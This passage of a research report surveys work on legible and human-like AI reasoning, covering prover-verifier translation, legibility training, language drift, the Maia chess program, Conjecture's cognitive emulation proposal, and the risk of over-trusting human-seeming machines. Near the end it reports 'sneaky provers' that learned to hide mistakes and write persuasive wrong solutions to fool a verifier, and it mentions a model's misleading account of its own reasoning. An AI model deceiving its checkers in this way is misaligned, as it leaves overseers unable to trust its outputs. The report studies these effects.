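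Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by using two models. The first, the solver, solves the problem however works best, and the second, the translator, rewrites its solution so that a verifier can check it. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the original method was right 22.3% of the time, though they suggest this was partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

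Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer as the solver, and 99.8% of the translations did. Their standard is much weaker than this report's standard of faithfulness, because a translation can meet it without describing how the solver found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept the same limit, since their method only helps people check a solution.

### What readable reasoning costs

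Other researchers have tried to make the reasoning itself easier to follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* describes a method that cuts off a model's chain of thought partway and gives it to three other models, the listeners. The first model earns a reward whenever a listener reaches the same answer. Averaged over four sets of reasoning problems, the results for one model, Qwen3-14B, were:

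| What training rewarded | Correct answers | Admitted a hint that changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Reasoning that others can follow | 48.1% | 69.9% |
| Correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% |
| Both, in separate stages | 53.0% | 68.4% |

The two-stage method improved both measures over the original model, so readable reasoning doesn't have to make a model worse than it was. It still scored one percentage point lower than training for correct answers alone. Combining both rewards in a single stage worked less well, perhaps because the rewards conflicted.

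The reasoning that models learn most from may also differ from the reasoning that people like to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different explanations of the same answers. Three of the four did best with DeepSeek-R1's original chains of thought. But 100 people, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation, rated R1's as the hardest to follow. R1's scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well people could follow each step, while short explanations that a program assembled from the relevant facts scored 4.84. These short explanations helped the models least. R1's chains of thought are often very long, which may partly explain both results. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) had already reported that correct, readable explanations can hold back a model's accuracy.

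*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 reasoning models by giving the first part of each one's reasoning to two weaker models and checking whether they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the relationship was weak (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, also among the four most accurate, ranked first.

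A mathematical argument suggests that some cost is unavoidable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* proves that any limit on how far a model may drift from human language also limits the reward it can earn. For each prompt, the paper measures drift as the average, over what people would write, of

*log [ P(person writes it) / P(model writes it) ]*

Drift covers the final answer as well as the reasoning, so the theorem is less worrying than it sounds. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same English. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, its drift is about 0.88. If it is right 99.9999% of the time, its drift is about 2.26, and drift grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. A model can therefore drift in this sense just by making fewer mistakes than people. The paper acknowledges that the drift can come entirely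 from the answers, but argues that on problems too hard for people, right answers would need reasoning that people don't produce.

The paper's experiments are more informative about readability. Its two weaker models had to learn something new to solve school mathematics problems, and reinforcement learning made their reasoning harder for other models to follow than training on written solutions did. A third model could already solve many of the problems, and its reasoning stayed about as readable. If this also holds for large models, keeping reasoning readable will reduce performance most on problems that nobody has yet solved. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, R1's reasoning became easier to read but slightly less accurate.

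### A chess program that makes human moves

Maia, a chess program, is probably the clearest example of a system built to behave like people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that Maia's developers trained a network like AlphaZero's to predict the moves people made in real games. Maia predicted these moves much better than existing chess programs did, and its developers could set it to match players of a particular strength. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adds that, unlike AlphaZero, Maia doesn't search ahead.

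The latest version, Maia-3, learned from fast online games between people, played from January 2023 to July 2025. *Chessformer* (2026) suggests using it as a human-like opponent or to help with teaching, because it can predict the mistakes a learner is likely to make. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves, according to *Amadeus* (2026), in positions that typically offer more than 30 legal moves. Researchers have also adapted Maia to individual players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that this once took at least 5,000 games from a player, while a newer method needs about 20.

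The share of moves a program predicts is an imperfect measure of how human it is. Suppose that in some position 60% of players castle and 40% move a knight. A program that always castles predicts 60% of the moves, which is the best anyone can do. A program that castles 60% of the time and moves the knight 40% of the time behaves more like the players, but it predicts only

*0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52*

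or 52% of the moves. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* criticises the usual measure for this reason.

Researchers have also used Maia to test whether human-like systems are easier to work with. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Karim Hamade and colleagues, 2024) studied chess teams of one strong program and one weak partner. In one version, a coin toss decided which of them made each move. A strong program that had learned to allow for its partner's likely moves did better in such a team than a program that was stronger on its own. The best move for an expert may lead to a position that a weaker player can't handle. The weak partners were versions of Maia, so the experiment shows the value of predicting a human-like partner, but not how well the teams would do with people. The strong program had to predict how its partner would play, much as the program watching Alice needed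 a model of her view of the city, but it didn't have to think like its partner.

### Conjecture's plan to emulate human thinking

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the founders of the London company Conjecture, proposed going much further in *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023). They wanted to build systems that reason and fail as people do. In Marr's terms, they wanted to match the steps of human thinking rather than the brain's neurons.

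Developers normally train a larger network and then find out what it has learned, but Leahy and Alfour mainly wanted to know in advance what a system could not do. They called any computation that nobody understands "magic" and wanted to use as little of it as possible. They would build a system from parts with predictable abilities, connected by steps that people could follow. Such a system might do the work of a human scientist without having unexpected abilities. They also argued that societies have long experience of managing people through checks, contracts and laws, but none of managing far more capable minds.

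The proposal has not produced a system that shows whether this is possible. In a December 2024 roadmap, Conjecture described its work as "cognitive software", with tools for building programs from language models in ways that developers can inspect. This keeps part of the original idea, but no public test seems to have examined whether such a program reasons as people do or has predictable limits.

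If the plan's parts are language models, a developer can connect ten calls in a sensible order and read the text that passes between them, but each call still involves billions of operations that nobody has explained. That text can be as misleading as Claude's account of carrying the 1. Smaller steps would help because people can check them more easily, but the system would then need many more steps.

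Thinking like a person doesn't make a system safe, either, because people lie and seek power. Leahy and Alfour could reply that these dangers are at least familiar, but our experience with people depends partly on limits that software doesn't have. People need to sleep, and a company can't make a thousand copies of an employee. A developer who accepted all of Conjecture's restrictions would also have to compete with companies that accepted none.

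### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building human knowledge into machines comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton describes a pattern in the history of AI, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, and it improves. Later the improvement stops, and a simpler program that makes better use of growing computing power overtakes it. He calls the lesson bitter because researchers enjoyed building in their own understanding, and doing so held back progress.

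Concept bottlenecks fit this pattern. Koh and colleagues mention early versions for recognising faces and animals, which were replaced by networks that predicted the answer directly from the image. Go is an even clearer case. In 2017 DeepMind compared a network trained on games between people with one that had only played against itself. The self-trained network was worse at predicting the moves of human professionals, but it won more games and overtook the other network within about a day of training.

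AlphaFold supports both sides. AlphaFold 2 succeeded partly because its designers built in knowledge about evolution and geometry, but AlphaFold 3 has a simpler design, as Sutton would expect.

Sutton's argument is strong when the only goal is to get the best results, but it is weaker against the systems in this section. Most of them learn human concepts from data rather than from hand-written rules. Muttenthaler and colleagues turned a limited set of human judgments into ten million training examples, using the kind of general method that benefits from more computing power. Sutton also measures success by performance, whereas a radiologist may accept a slightly less accurate program if she can correct it.

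She would accept this only while her corrections improved the results. Asimov Press describes a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers, but argues that a human partner had nothing to add once AlphaZero arrived. If the same happens in medicine, a doctor's corrections could eventually make a program's results worse. Hospitals would need to measure whether corrections help, and not assume that a program is safer because someone can change its answer.

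### Should machines think like aliens instead?

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, argues that the most useful machines would be "cognitive aliens" that find what people miss. A machine that reasons like a scientist mostly produces ideas that scientists would have had anyway.

A simple calculation shows why difference can be valuable. Suppose that a person and a machine each estimate the same quantity, with errors of the same typical size, and that we average their estimates. If each has an error variance of 1 and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the variance of the average is

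*(1 + ρ) / 2*

Averaging a person's estimate with a machine's helps more when their errors are less correlated. If each estimate has an error variance of 1, the average has a variance of 0.5 when the errors are uncorrelated, but 0.9 when their correlation is 0.8. The person doesn't have to understand the machine for this to work, but the machine has to be about as accurate as the person.

Jamshid Sourati and Evans tested a version of the idea in *Accelerating Science with Human-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They wanted to predict which materials would be found to have useful properties, such as turning heat into electricity, and which existing drugs might treat other diseases. Most programs for this task use only the content of research papers, but theirs also used information about who wrote them. It took random walks through the literature, moving for example from a property to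 someone who had studied it, and then to a material that person had also worked on. If many walks connected a material to a property, some scientist was probably in a good position to discover the link. Adding the author information improved the predictions by up to 400%.

Sourati and Evans then reversed the method to look for links that seemed plausible from the content of the papers but that few scientists were in a position to notice. Scientists who did find these links usually found them much later. When Sourati and Evans used equations from physics to estimate how good the suggested materials were, the overlooked ones often scored as well as the others or better. Laboratory tests would be stronger evidence, because a material can score well in a calculation even if nobody can make it.

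These suggestions were alien only in that people were unlikely to think of them. Each paired a known material or drug with a known property, so any specialist could understand and test it. The experiments therefore support building machines that search in different places from people, but they don't show that machines need concepts people can't understand.

Research on knee X-rays is stronger evidence against relying on existing concepts. Black patients in the United States tend to report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to radiologists. In 2021, Emma Pierson and her colleagues trained a network to predict patients' pain directly from X-rays in the same collection. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the difference in pain between the groups, compared with 9% for the radiologists' severity grade. The X-rays contained signs of pain that the standard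 grade missed, and a bottleneck model limited to the radiologists' concepts could have missed them too.

Koh and colleagues suggest adding a second route from the image to the answer, so that the model can use information outside its list of concepts. But then a radiologist who changed the score for bone spurs could not be sure that this removed the spur's influence, because the model might also detect the spur by the second route. Developers could instead use an unrestricted network to discover that the list is missing something, then find out what it is and add it. That would take work like what the chess researchers did with AlphaZero.

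### Copying human mistakes

A system that learns from people also learns their mistakes. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) looked for known human biases in Maia's moves and found most of them. For example, Maia showed a greater bias toward captures and checks than Leela, a strong program that taught itself chess. These biases help when Maia stands in for a human opponent but harm a player who wants good advice.

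The same applies outside chess. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgments contain flaws and contradictions, and that people from different cultures may group things differently. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that a network could reproduce or amplify social biases. A system trained to match the average person can also match many individuals poorly.

Developers can limit the damage by giving a system human concepts without the conclusions people draw from them. A bottleneck model, for example, can use the concept of a bone spur but learn from patients' later health how much a spur matters. This works only if somebody has measured that outcome and the concepts are sound. It can't correct a severity grade that misses some patients' pain, for instance.

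### A familiar voice

People may also trust a machine more than they should because it seems human. Adam Waytz and colleagues (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some had a self-driving car, and others had the same car with a name, Iris, and a female voice. The people with Iris trusted their car more, although both cars drove in exactly the same way. They also blamed it less after an accident that another driver had caused.

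Language models can seem human in far more ways than Iris could, and training them to write readable solutions could add to the danger. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers learned to hide their mistakes better, and people seemed to find the mistakes harder to spot, although the team warns that this part of the study had design flaws. A prover rewarded only for convincing a small verifier could learn to write persuasive solutions that were wrong more than 80% of the time. A company could accidentally produce the same result by training its model to please readers without checking whether the answers were correct.

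This is a good argument against giving machines human voices and personalities where mistakes matter, but a weaker one against giving them human concepts, because a machine can use the concept of a bone spur without having a name or a friendly manner. Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people relied less on an AI system that seemed less human also concerned its appearance. Ying and colleagues' case for human-like systems depends instead on the machine failing where people expect it to. Developers could test this by asking users to predict a system's mistakes before they see its answers. If users become more confident without predicting the mistakes any better, the system only seems familiar.
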